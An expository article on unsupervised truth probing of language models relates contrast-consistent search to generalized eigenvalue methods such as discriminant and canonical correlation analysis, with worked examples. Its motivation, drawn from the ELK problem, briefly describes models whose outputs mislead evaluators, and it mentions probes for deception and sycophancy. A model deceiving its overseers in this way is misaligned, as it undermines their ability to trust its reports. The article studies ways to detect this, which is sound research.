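# Classical generalized eigenvalue methods and the unsupervised search for truth directions in language models

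## Contrast pairs, covariance matrices and the generalized eigenvalue problem

Unsupervised truth probing searches a language model's internal activations for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, without being told which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a small classifier so that the probabilities it gives to a statement and to its negation sum to one. Later researchers found that a single matrix computation does much the same job. That computation is related to older statistical methods: linear discriminant analysis, which separates labelled groups; canonical correlation analysis, which finds what two sets of measurements have in common; and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions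 in which data vary most. All of these reduce to an eigenvalue problem, usually a generalized one. One can therefore compare the old and new methods mathematically, before running any model, and work out which structure each can detect and which it must miss.

### Activations, probes and truth directions

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer updates one vector for each token. An activation is that vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, it has 4,096 entries. Researchers usually use the activation at the last token because information in these models flows only forward through the text, so only the last position can have information from the whole text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi,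 2026) takes this approach.

A linear probe gives each activation x a score w'x, the sum of the entries of x weighted by the entries of a fixed vector w. This score is the position of x along the direction w. Finding w is routine when the statements are labelled. Poulis and colleagues subtract the mean activation from every example and fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of truth as 1/(1 + exp(−w'x)). They call the fitted w the truth direction at that layer. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

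Much of the support for the idea that truth might have a direction came from plots of activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran simple statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, through the LLaMA-2 models and plotted the activations along the two directions of largest variance. True and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. Marks and Tegmark also called a feature salient when the activations have large variance along its direction, a concept that is important for unsupervised methods.

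The idea of a single truth direction is an idealisation. A truth direction is better understood as one that works for a particular layer, kind of statement and prompt, and how well it works beyond those has to be tested. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and found near-perfect separation from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, however, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning that they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. For arithmetic, a usable direction appeared only in later layers, and telling the model to judge correctness changed the direction again. A single direction may also be insufficient. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared a single axis with a full supervised probe in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The axis reached 0.938 against the probe's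 0.989 on 45 pairs of common facts, but only 0.638 against 0.841 on a mixture of two harder datasets.

Supervised probes need labels, which may not be available in the cases that matter most. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the general problem, now known as ELK, of getting a model to report what it knows even when its outputs would mislead. Their example is a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the predicted picture looks fine, although the model must have taken the tampering into account to predict it correctly. People can label the easy cases, but on the hard ones human evaluators "would often answer incorrectly". Burns and colleagues raise a similar worry about ordinary training. A model that imitates people may repeat their mistakes, and a model rewarded for human approval may produce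 errors that its raters cannot detect. A probe that needs no labels would avoid this difficulty, provided that it found truth and not something else.

### A contrast pair and its centring

Instead of labels, Burns and colleagues use the fact that exactly one of the answers "Yes" and "No" to a yes-or-no question is true. They write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The symbol x+ stands for both the first text and its activations, and x- for both the second text and its activations. A program can turn any list of yes-or-no questions into such pairs without knowing which answers are true. Any two mutually exclusive answers will also work, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

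Some pairs in the literature take more knowledge to write. Writing a pair like Vicidomini's "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" requires knowing that exactly one of the two sentences is true. Vicidomini therefore counts the construction of such a dataset as supervised, even if the search that follows uses no truth labels.

The activations of the cat pair differ because one text is true and the other false, and because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The appended word probably accounts for most of the raw difference, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) expect in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. A search for whatever distinguishes x+ from x- would therefore find the word.

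Centring deals with this by subtracting the mean of all x+ activations from each x+, and the mean of all x- activations from each x-. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation encodes the last word, with +20 for "Yes" and −20 for "No", and another encodes truth, with +2 for a true text and −2 for a false one. For "Are cats mammals?", a question from Burns and colleagues, the truth coordinate is +2 in x+ and −2 in x-. For "Is 22+59=237?", also from their paper, it is −2 in x+ and +2 in x-. The word coordinate of x+ is +20 for every question, so its mean is +20 and subtraction reduces it to zero. The truth coordinate of x+ is +2 for about half of a large set of questions and −2 for the rest, so its mean is near zero and subtraction barely changes it.

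Centring removes only a constant offset, so if the effect of "Yes" on the activation varies with the question, the varying part remains. Different prompt wordings produce different offsets, which is presumably why Burns and colleagues centre separately for each prompt. Centring preserves the truth coordinate only because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. If every question in the set had the answer "Yes", the mean of x+ along the truth coordinate would be +2, and centring would remove the truth signal along with the effect of the word. Burns and colleagues balance their datasets so that both answers are right equally often, but checking or arranging this balance requires labels.

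The position at which one reads the activation also matters. x+ and x- have different tokens at the answer word, but if a full stop follows and one reads the activation there, the token is the same in both, so any difference between the activations must come from earlier in the text. Vicidomini measured the effect on embeddings, the vectors with which a model starts before any layer has computed anything. With the full stop, the AUROC at that stage was 0.500, as expected. Without it, the average over six models was 0.534. This excess is small, but it cannot reflect any judgement about truth, because it is present before the first layer. Subtracting two means would not have removed this difference, because Vicidomini's pairs end in many different words.

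### Two matrices that summarise the pairs

From here on, x+ and x- are centred. Nearly everything the methods use is contained in two d-by-d matrices, where d is the length of an activation. The pooled covariance is

S = Cov(x+) + Cov(x-),

and for any direction w the number w'Sw is the variance of the scores w'x+ plus the variance of the scores w'x-. It measures salience along w. The cross-covariance is

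N = Cov(x+, x-) + Cov(x-, x+),

where the second term is the transpose of the first and makes N symmetric. The number w'Nw is twice the covariance between the score of a text and the score of its partner. It is positive along directions where the two members of a pair move together, as they do for anything that depends on the question alone. It is negative where they move oppositely, as they should for truth.

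The differences x+ − x- have covariance matrix S − N. To see this, start from Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b), which holds for any two random numbers a and b. With a = w'x+ and b = w'x-, the right-hand side becomes w'Sw − w'Nw for every w. Changing the sign of b shows that the sums x+ + x- have covariance matrix S + N. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on successors to CCS, used the first identity to explain why looking for variance among the differences also favours negation consistency: the term −w'Nw is larger along directions where a high score for a statement goes with a low score for its negation. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, use both matrices. They call the matrix of sums the commonality matrix, because it keeps what the two texts share, and the matrix of differences the displacement matrix.

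A variance cannot be negative, so w'Sw − w'Nw and w'Sw + w'Nw are both at least zero. It follows that the ratio

w'Nw / w'Sw,

the pair correlation along w, always lies between −1 and +1. It equals −1 exactly when the sums have no variance along w, that is, when w'x+ = −w'x- for every pair. It equals +1 when the two scores are always identical. A direction is contrast-consistent when its pair correlation is close to −1, and a truth direction ought to be contrast-consistent. The converse does not hold, and much of the trouble with these methods comes from that.

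Swapping the two members of a centred pair leaves S and N unchanged, because the pair contributes x+x+' + x-x-' to S and x+x-' + x-x+' to N, and exchanging x+ and x- changes neither sum. Vicidomini proves the corresponding lemma for differences. Swapping the members multiplies their difference by −1, which leaves the product of the difference with itself unchanged, so the main axis of the differences cannot depend on which member anyone designated as true. A method that uses the data only through S and N therefore cannot use labels, and it cannot determine which end of its direction means "true".

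### An example with five coordinates

A small invented example lets the reader follow each method by hand. Its activations have five independent coordinates, each of which behaves differently across a contrast pair.

The truth coordinate carries the signal that one hopes to find. Let y be +1 when "Yes" is the right answer and −1 when "No" is, each for half the questions. Then

x+ = 2y + noise and x- = −2y + noise,

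where the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Since y has mean 0 and variance 1, the signal 2y has variance 4, so Var(x+) = 4 + 1 = 5. Var(x-) is 5 as well, and S = 10. The noise terms share nothing with each other or with y, so the covariance between the members comes from the signal alone: Cov(2y, −2y) = −4. Adding the transpose, which for a single coordinate is the same number again, gives N = −8. The pair correlation is −8/10 = −0.80, and noise is the only reason why it falls short of −1.

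The difference x+ − x- equals 4y plus two noise terms, so its variance is 16 + 2 = 18, which matches S − N = 10 + 8. In the sum, y cancels and only the noise remains, so the variance is 2, which matches S + N = 10 − 8. This coordinate is a very good detector, with an AUROC of about 0.998, because true texts score around +2 and false ones around −2 with unit noise.

The other coordinates are unrelated to truth, and each has an AUROC of 0.5. The topic coordinate, like the subject of a question, is the same in both texts of a pair, apart from a little noise. The loud coordinate has a large variance that is almost all noise, with a small component that has opposite signs in the two texts. The quiet coordinate has a very small variance, but its variation is almost perfectly opposite within each pair. The rival coordinate has the same form as the truth coordinate but is stronger. It is +3z in one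 text and −3z in the other, plus noise of variance 1, where z is +1 or −1 independently of y. The variable z could be the sign of some other property on which the two answers differ.

| Coordinate | Signal in x+ and x- | Noise variance | S | N | Pair correlation | S − N | S + N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | opposite, variance 4 | 1 | 10 | −8 | −0.80 | 18 | 2 |
| topic | identical, variance 36 | 1 | 74 | 72 | +0.97 | 2 | 146 |
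| loud | opposite, variance 1 | 24 | 50 | −2 | −0.04 | 52 | 48 |
| quiet | opposite, variance 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.021 | −0.02 | −0.95 | 0.041 | 0.001 |
| rival | opposite, variance 9 | 1 | 20 | −18 | −0.90 | 38 | 2 |

The calculations omit the rival coordinate until it is needed, because it is a difficulty for any method that identifies truth only by its flip between x+ and x-. Failure on the other four coordinates therefore shows a fault specific to the method.

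Truth has the most negative N of the four, at −8, but other coordinates rank above it on other simple measures. Topic has the largest S, loud has the largest variance among the differences (52, against 18 for truth), and quiet has the lowest pair correlation (−0.95, against −0.80 for truth). Schouten and Bloem describe cases like quiet in real activations. When the variance along a direction is already tiny, the scores of a statement and its negation will nearly cancel whatever the direction represents, so the apparent consistency is "not indicative of anything meaningful".

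The algebra also holds for unbalanced labels, but the values in the truth row depend heavily on the balance. If "Yes" is right in 90% of the questions, the variance of 2y after centring falls from 4 to 1.44. S becomes 4.88, N becomes −2.88, and the pair correlation weakens to −0.59, even though the model represents truth as well as before. If "Yes" is always right, S is 2, N is 0, and the coordinate contains only noise.

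The example is also simpler than real activations because its coordinates are independent, so S and N are diagonal and every feature has its own axis. In a real model, the direction for truth may be oblique to the direction for something else. Schouten and Bloem point out that the best direction for telling true from false then differs from the direction in which x- must move to reach x+, while in the example the two coincide.

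### The generalized eigenvalue problem

Each of the simple counts above is a ratio of the form

r(w) = w'Aw / w'Bw

for some pair of symmetric matrices A and B, where B gives a positive number w'Bw for every w other than zero. With A = N and B = S it is the pair correlation. With A = S − N and B the identity matrix I, it is the variance of the differences per unit length of w. To find the best direction, one looks for the w at which the ratio stops changing.

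The derivative of w'Aw with respect to w is 2Aw, and that of w'Bw is 2Bw. By the quotient rule, the derivative of the ratio is

2(Aw − r(w)Bw) / w'Bw.

This is zero exactly when Aw = r(w)Bw. Writing λ for the value of the ratio gives the generalized eigenvalue problem, which is to find a vector w and a number λ with

Aw = λBw.

The solutions w are the generalized eigenvectors, and the numbers λ are their eigenvalues. *Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems* (Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley, 2019) derives the same equation from a constrained maximisation. Rescaling w does not change the ratio, so we can require w'Bw = 1 and maximise w'Aw alone. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative of w'Aw − λ(w'Bw − 1) to zero gives Aw = λBw. When B = I, the constraint fixes the ordinary length of w, and the equation becomes the standard eigenvalue problem Aw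 = λw. PCA is the case in which A is a covariance matrix and B = I.

A problem with d coordinates has d eigenvectors. The one with the largest eigenvalue maximises the ratio, the one with the smallest minimises it, and those in between are points where the ratio rises in some directions and falls in others. In the running example, S and N are diagonal, so the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. The pair correlation along any w is then a weighted average of the values in the table, where each coordinate's weight is its diagonal entry in S times the square of its entry in w. This average cannot lie outside the range of those values, so its maximum and minimum occur at single coordinates.

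The matrix A need not be a covariance matrix and may have negative eigenvalues. EleutherAI note that the eigenvalue largest in absolute value may then not be the most positive one. Taken as an ordinary eigenvalue problem, N in the example has eigenvalues 72, −8, −2 and −0.02 (without rival). A numerical routine that returns the eigenvector for the eigenvalue largest in absolute value will therefore return topic, the coordinate on which the two texts agree most, even when the user is looking for opposites.

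### Whitening

A change of coordinates turns a generalized problem into an ordinary one. Let B^(1/2) be the symmetric matrix whose square is B, and put v = B^(1/2)w. Then w'Bw = v'v, and the ratio becomes

v'Mv / v'v, with M = B^(−1/2) A B^(−1/2).

One solves Mv = λv and then recovers w = B^(−1/2)v. When B is the covariance matrix of some data, multiplying the data by B^(−1/2) is called whitening. The whitened data have covariance B^(−1/2) B B^(−1/2) = I, so every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.

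In the running example, whitening by S means dividing each coordinate by the square root of its entry in S. This shrinks truth by a factor of 3.2, topic by 8.6 and loud by 7.1, and enlarges quiet by a factor of about 6.9. Every entry of S is now 1, and the entries of N are now the pair correlations −0.80, +0.97, −0.04 and −0.95. Whitening erases salience, which helps if a large but irrelevant coordinate was obscuring truth, but hurts if the small coordinates are small because they contain nothing of interest.

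Whitening also requires B to be invertible, and with real activations it often is not. Burns and colleagues drew 600 training pairs from most of their datasets. After centring, 600 pairs taken under one prompt span at most 1,198 dimensions, while an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. The data do not vary in the remaining dimensions, so the ratio there is 0/0. The usual fix, which Ghojogh and colleagues call a "numeric hack", is to replace B with B + εI for a small positive ε such as 0.00001. One can also discard the dimensions with no variance first, as Schouten and Bloem do in some of their experiments with CCS.

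### What the equation leaves open

If w solves Aw = λBw, so does −w, with the same eigenvalue. A probe with direction w classifies the statement about cats as true and a probe with −w classifies it as false, but both have the same objective value. The swapping argument shows that S and N contain no information that could decide between the two, so the sign has to be chosen some other way. EleutherAI use labelled examples and choose the sign with the better AUROC. Burns and colleagues score both signs on the test set and report the higher accuracy. This is fine for measuring how good the direction is, but someone without labels can't do it. They also suggest that conjunctions could settle the sign in principle, because "A and B" is true only when both A and B are, so conjunctions should be true less often than their parts.

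Tied eigenvalues are a worse problem than the undetermined sign, because they leave the direction itself undetermined. If u and v are linearly independent eigenvectors with the same λ, then A(au + bv) = λB(au + bv) for any numbers a and b, so every nonzero combination of u and v is also a solution and gives the same ratio. The software still returns a vector, but rounding error or the details of the algorithm determine which one.

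Suppose the running example has a second coordinate with exactly the same statistics as truth, ±2v with noise variance 1, where v is +1 or −1 independently of y. Every direction in the plane of the two coordinates then has S = 10 and N = −8, so S and N cannot be used to choose between probes in this plane, even though the probes differ in accuracy. A probe along the truth axis that compares the scores of x+ and x- answers 99.8% of questions correctly. A probe at 45 degrees is about 75% accurate, because it does well when y and v agree but can only guess when they disagree and the two signals cancel. A probe along the other axis is 50% accurate.

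Exact ties of this sort are normal in a small sample, though they would be a coincidence in a large population of questions. In the earlier example of 600 pairs, the centred sums x+ plus x- span at most 599 dimensions, so of the 1,198 dimensions that the data occupy, at least 599 are orthogonal to every sum. Along each of these, w'x+ = −w'x- for all 600 pairs, and the sample pair correlation is exactly −1. Even if truth lies somewhere in that space, the pair correlation cannot pick it out, because every direction there has a perfect score. Using more pairs than coordinates would remove the tie, as would first reducing the activations to a few dozen dimensions. Adding εI to S also breaks the tie. Among equally consistent directions, the amended ratio −w'Sw / (w'Sw + εw'w) is closer to −1 for those with more variance, so this numerical adjustment also restores some of the salience that whitening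 had removed.

The methods differ mainly in what they maximise and what they hold fixed while doing so. They largely use the same information, namely the variance of the activations, the covariance within pairs and, in some cases, labels.

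## Linear discriminant analysis, with and without labels

Linear discriminant analysis normally uses labels. Ronald Fisher introduced it in 1936 to tell species apart using several measurements at once. If the true and false activations are both Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, it gives the most accurate linear probe, which makes it a useful standard for judging probes trained without labels. Some variants of the method don't need labels. One treats each contrast pair as its own class, and another compares two measures of spread to look for hidden groups.

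### Fisher's criterion

Suppose that every activation has a label, true or false. Let δ be the mean of the true activations minus the mean of the false ones. Let W be the within-class covariance, which is the covariance of the activations after subtracting from each one the mean of its own class. Fisher's criterion for a direction w is the ratio

(w'δ)² / w'Ww.

The numerator is the squared gap between the two classes' average scores, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within a class. A wide gap separates the classes poorly if the scores within each class are spread even more widely.

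Since (w'δ)² = w'δδ'w, the best w solves the generalized eigenvalue problem δδ'w = λWw. The left-hand side is the vector δ multiplied by the number δ'w, so Ww must be a multiple of δ. Therefore

w ∝ W^(−1)δ, with λ = δ'W^(−1)δ.

The matrix δδ' has rank one, so every other eigenvalue is zero and two classes give a single discriminant direction. With k classes there are up to k − 1 such directions, and they span Fisher's subspace. For two Gaussian classes with the same W, the AUROC of the best probe is Φ(√(λ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

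In the running example, the truth coordinate has a gap of 4 and a within-class variance of 1, while topic, loud and quiet have no gap. Linear discriminant analysis therefore puts all the weight on truth, and λ is 16. The large variance of topic does not affect the result, because with labels we can see that none of it is related to truth.

Researchers also use the ratio of between-class to within-class variance to choose a layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, computed this ratio for statements on six topics. In Llama-3.1-8B the ratio was highest at layer 12. In the older Llama-2-7B, only the statements about Spanish translations showed a peak. Poulis and colleagues found that different tasks peak at different layers even within one model, so a layer chosen for one dataset may be a poor choice for another.

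### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark proposed two versions of mass-mean probing. The plain version scores an activation x by δ'x, where δ is the difference of class means. The corrected version scores it by δ'W^(−1)x, which they point out is exactly Fisher's solution. They also prove that logistic regression finds the same direction as the corrected version, given unlimited data from two Gaussian classes with a common covariance.

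They used the corrected probe only on held-out statements from the dataset it was trained on. They tested transfer to other datasets only with the plain difference of means, so those results are not evidence about discriminant analysis. The plain probe transferred about as well as logistic regression and CCS on LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, but worse on the 7B model.

The plain difference of means did better in interventions. Marks and Tegmark had the models judge statements about Spanish words, and added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements. They scaled the direction so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. An effect of 0 means that the model's answers did not change, and 1 means that it accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the difference of means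 had an effect of 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B, against 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70B model the effects were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. Across both models, four training sets and both directions of change (false to true and true to false), the difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons.

These effects are weaker evidence about truth than they may seem. Marks and Tegmark also took text that makes no factual claims and computed the difference of means between text ending in likely words and text ending in unlikely ones. In the 13B model, adding this vector to false statements had an effect of 0.70, nearly as large as that of the vector from statements about cities. They suggest this is because true translations are also much more probable as text.

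Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later checked these results by training classifiers on the wording of the statements alone, without a language model. On the datasets that compare two numbers, these classifiers reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy, so a probe's success within those datasets shows little. But a wording classifier trained on the number datasets and tested on Spanish translations scored 0.49, which is chance level, while the published probes reached 0.97. I think transfer of this kind is the best evidence in the study that the probes use something other than surface features.

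### The direction that separates and the direction that moves

Fisher's solution and the difference of means generally point in different directions. Fisher's solution is the best direction for reading a feature, and the difference of means is the direction in which activations move when the feature changes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about brain recordings, and calls the first direction a filter and the second a pattern.

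In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a disturbance such as a heartbeat, and another records the disturbance alone. The best way to read the signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, with weights (1, −1). Changing the signal affects only the first sensor, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second sensor contains no signal, but it has a large weight because it helps cancel the disturbance.

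Another of their examples has class means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and a within-class covariance matrix with variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. Then δ = (3, 0), and W^(−1)δ is proportional to (1, 2), so the second coordinate gets twice the weight of the first even though its mean is the same in both classes. The first coordinate alone has an AUROC of about 0.98, and the filter has one above 0.999.

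Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from a filter to its pattern. If Σ is the covariance of all the data, the pattern of a filter w is proportional to Σw. With two equally large classes, Σ = W + δδ'/4, so for Fisher's filter

Σw = (W + δδ'/4)W^(−1)δ = (1 + λ/4)δ.

The pattern is therefore the difference of class means, so one of the two mass-mean probes is a filter and the other is that filter's pattern. This explains why the filter might be better for detecting a feature and the pattern for changing it.

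The prediction does not always hold in practice. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better for detection and the difference of means was better for steering. For sycophancy, the reverse was true, which they attribute partly to the data. The algebra shows only that δ is the average difference between the labelled groups, so δ also includes any other average differences between them.

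The distinction also matters for claims that truth has a different direction in every task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the weight vectors of probes for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, and concluded that models encode truth differently in different domains. More similar probes transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. But weight vectors are filters, which depend on the background covariance, so they can differ between tasks even when truth is encoded in the same way. Suppose that the two-dimensional example has a covariance of −0.30 in one task and +0.30 in another, with the same class means. The filters are then (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose cosine is −0.6. On the second task, the first task's filter has an AUROC of only 0.90, while the difference of means still has 0.98. Comparing patterns as well as filters would help to distinguish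 a change in how truth is encoded from a change in the background.

### Too few activations, equal means and confounded labels

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a replication on Llama-2-13b-chat, trained eight kinds of probe on each of 18 datasets. Discriminant analysis did well on data like its training data but transferred worst of the eight. A difference-of-means probe transferred best, recovering on average 92.8% of the accuracy attainable by training on each dataset directly. In a comment on the replication, a *Geometry of Truth* author reported the same weakness in discriminant analysis.

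A change in background covariance between datasets could explain this, but so could a shortage of data. Each probe had 400 training questions, while an activation in this model has 5,120 entries. W therefore has no inverse, and the training activations have no within-class variance along some directions. Fisher's ratio is infinite along any of these directions where the class means differ. Such directions exist even for random labels, so perfect separation in training is not evidence of a good probe. Bickel and Levina (2004) proved that when dimensions greatly outnumber samples, Fisher's rule with a pseudo-inverse can do no better than guessing in the worst case. A rule that ignores correlations between coordinates can still work under fairly general conditions. The difference of means also ignores correlations, which may be why it transfers well.

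Held-out data guard against this kind of false success. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations. On held-out statements, the probes scored AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the original model.

More data does not help if the class means are equal, because δ is then zero, and so is Fisher's criterion for every w. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues showing that this limit applies to linear probes in general. When the class means are equal, the best linear predictor under any convex loss gives the same output for every activation. Such data can still encode truth. Consider a coordinate that is +2 for true affirmative and false negated statements, and −2 for false affirmative and true negated ones. In a balanced mixture both class means are zero, but anyone who knows whether a statement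 is negated can tell from the coordinate whether it is true.

If the training set contains only affirmative statements, the same coordinate looks like an excellent truth direction. Something like this probably explains why some of Poulis and colleagues' probes ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards. At layer 7 of their model, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and one that does not reverse explained about 10%. By layer 12 the two were about equal, and in the middle layers the direction that does not reverse explained more.

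The running example shows how a confounded label affects the weights. Suppose that the rival coordinate always agrees with truth in the labelled data, so that true texts have +2 on truth and +3 on rival, and false texts have −2 and −3. Then δ is (4, 6) and W is the identity, so the probe weights truth and rival in the ratio 2 to 3. The probe is almost perfect on data like its training data, but its AUROC is 0.73 where rival is independent of truth and about 0.02 where rival is always opposed to truth.

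A few training texts in which rival and truth disagree can greatly improve Fisher's discriminant, provided that W is well estimated. Suppose that the two disagree in 10% of the labelled texts. The gap along rival falls only from 6 to 4.8, but its within-class variance rises from 1 to 4.24, because each class now contains texts with both values of rival. Fisher's weights become 4 on truth and 1.13 on rival, and the AUROC on data where the two are independent rises to 0.98. The difference of means has weights 4 and 4.8 and an AUROC of 0.75. The covariance correction therefore helps here, although it has performed poorly with small samples.

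Real datasets have confounds of this strength. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to its text. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. Training on statements about cities together with their negations therefore breaks the link between truth and probable text, and it improved transfer, mainly to negated translations. The problem also seems to shrink as models improve. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold. The probes succeeded on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

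Some confounds cannot be removed by adding exceptions to the dataset, because no exceptions are available. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". When people supply the labels, every label agrees with what those people believe, and relabelling by the same people will not change that.

### Contrast pairs as classes

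Discriminant analysis needs classes, but they need not be "true" and "false". One can treat each contrast pair as a class with two members and ask which directions best tell the pairs apart. The mean of a centred pair is (x+ + x-)/2, and its members lie at ±(x+ − x-)/2 from that mean. Summing over the two members and averaging over pairs gives

within-pair scatter = (S − N)/2 and between-pair scatter = (S + N)/2.

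When each pair is its own class, Fisher's ratio along w is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the pair correlation along w. The ratio increases with ρ, so discriminant analysis on pair identity ranks directions from highest to lowest pair correlation and puts the contrast-consistent ones last.

| Coordinate | Within-pair scatter | Between-pair scatter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| topic | 1 | 73 | 73 |
| loud | 26 | 24 | 0.92 |
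| truth | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| quiet | 0.0205 | 0.0005 | 0.024 |

The top direction tracks topic, because the subject of a question best identifies which pair a text came from. Taking the smallest ratio instead favors directions that separate the two texts within a pair, but it selects them for varying little between pairs, whether or not they track truth.

Bar-Hillel and colleagues' relevant component analysis uses small groups in a similar way. The user supplies groups of points known to share a class, without saying which class, and the method whitens the data by the within-group covariance. This shrinks whatever varies within the groups, on the assumption that such variation is irrelevant. The assumption is wrong for contrast pairs, because their members always belong to opposite classes. With contrast pairs as the groups, the method would shrink truth by a factor of 3 and leave topic unchanged.

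It is possible to say exactly what labels would add. Suppose that someone who knew the answers wrote every difference as the true text minus the false one. This leaves S − N unchanged, but the mean of the differences is now δ, provided that the labels are balanced, and

S − N = δδ' + C,

where C is the covariance of these differences around their mean. For truth, the total of 18 splits into 16 from the steady step between false and true and 2 from noise. For loud, all 52 is variation around a mean of zero. Without labels only the totals are available, and loud looks like the stronger signal.

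### Invariant coordinate selection

The shape of the distribution can sometimes make this split even though covariances cannot. A constant shift between true and false statements produces two clusters, while Gaussian noise produces one. In *Invariant co‐ordinate selection*, Tyler, Critchley and colleagues (2009) developed a general method that can use such differences. It compares two scatter matrices, V1 and V2, which both measure how the data spread but give different weight to distant points. The method solves V2w = ρV1w, where ρ is an eigenvalue. If the data have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, the two matrices are proportional and all the eigenvalues are equal. An eigenvalue that differs from the rest indicates some other structure, possibly clusters.

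Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues (2026) restate the main theorem in *Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher discriminant subspace*. It applies to data from a mixture of elliptical groups with different centres and the same within-group scatter matrix. If the data have p dimensions and the centres span q dimensions, at least p − q of the eigenvalues are equal. If exactly p − q are equal, the eigenvectors for the other q span Fisher's subspace. In that case, with two groups, one eigenvalue differs from the rest, and its eigenvector is W^(−1)δ, the direction that labelled discriminant analysis would find.

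A common choice is to take the ordinary covariance matrix as V1. V2 is a similar matrix in which each point has a weight proportional to its squared distance from the mean, measured after whitening. For independent coordinates, the eigenvalue of a coordinate is

(κ + p − 1)/(p + 2),

where κ is the average fourth power of the coordinate after rescaling it to variance 1. A Gaussian coordinate has κ = 3 and eigenvalue 1. In the running example without rival, assume that topic, loud and quiet are Gaussian. The truth coordinate takes the values ±2 plus noise, which gives κ = 1.72 and an eigenvalue of 0.79. The other three eigenvalues are 1, so the method identifies truth without labels or even contrast pairs. The variance of each coordinate has no effect on the result.

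With two Gaussian groups, the exceptional eigenvalue is the smallest if the smaller group makes up more than (3 − √3)/6 of the data, or about 21%, and the largest if it makes up less. At exactly that proportion, every eigenvalue is 1 and the method finds nothing. It also fails for three groups of equal size and common covariance if one is centred at zero and the other two lie at equal distances on either side. Becquart and colleagues conclude from theory and simulations that such failures are rare and that the method works in very general settings.

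Language model activations pose a more basic difficulty, because features other than truth also divide them into groups. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-7B's activations for number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. The theorem also covers these groups, so Fisher's subspace includes the directions that separate them. Adding rival to the running example produces four groups, with eigenvalues of 0.82 for truth, 0.77 for rival and 1 for the rest. The method finds the right plane, but the direction in it with the eigenvalue furthest from 1 is rival. Burns and colleagues also tried searching directly for a direction along which the pair differences form two clusters. That search relies on the same kind of information and can also find another feature instead of truth.

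The method also needs more activations than dimensions. When 600 centred pairs in 4,096 dimensions are whitened within the space they occupy, every activation ends up at exactly the same distance from the mean. All the weights in V2 are then equal, so V2 is a multiple of V1 and every direction has the same eigenvalue. PCA could first reduce the activations to a few dozen dimensions, but truth would have to be salient enough to survive the reduction.

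## Canonical correlation analysis between statements and their negations

Canonical correlation analysis finds what two sets of measurements of the same items have in common. Here the items are questions, and the two sets are the activations x+ and x-. Bach and Jordan (2005) show in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Canonical Correlation Analysis* that discriminant analysis is a special case. If the second set consists of class labels, the method returns Fisher's directions.

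With contrast pairs, x- can replace the labels as a noisy label for x+, because it also depends on the right answer. In the running example, the truth coordinate of x+ has a correlation of 0.89 with the right answer y. Its correlation with the truth coordinate of x- is −0.80, which is 0.89 squared with the sign reversed. The magnitude is smaller because both coordinates are noisy.

### Two views and two weight vectors

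*Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (Hotelling, 1936) introduced canonical correlation analysis for problems such as comparing people's mental test scores with their physical measurements. In another example, two marksmen fire side by side at the same moment. The wind moves both shots horizontally and vertically, and each marksman also makes their own errors.

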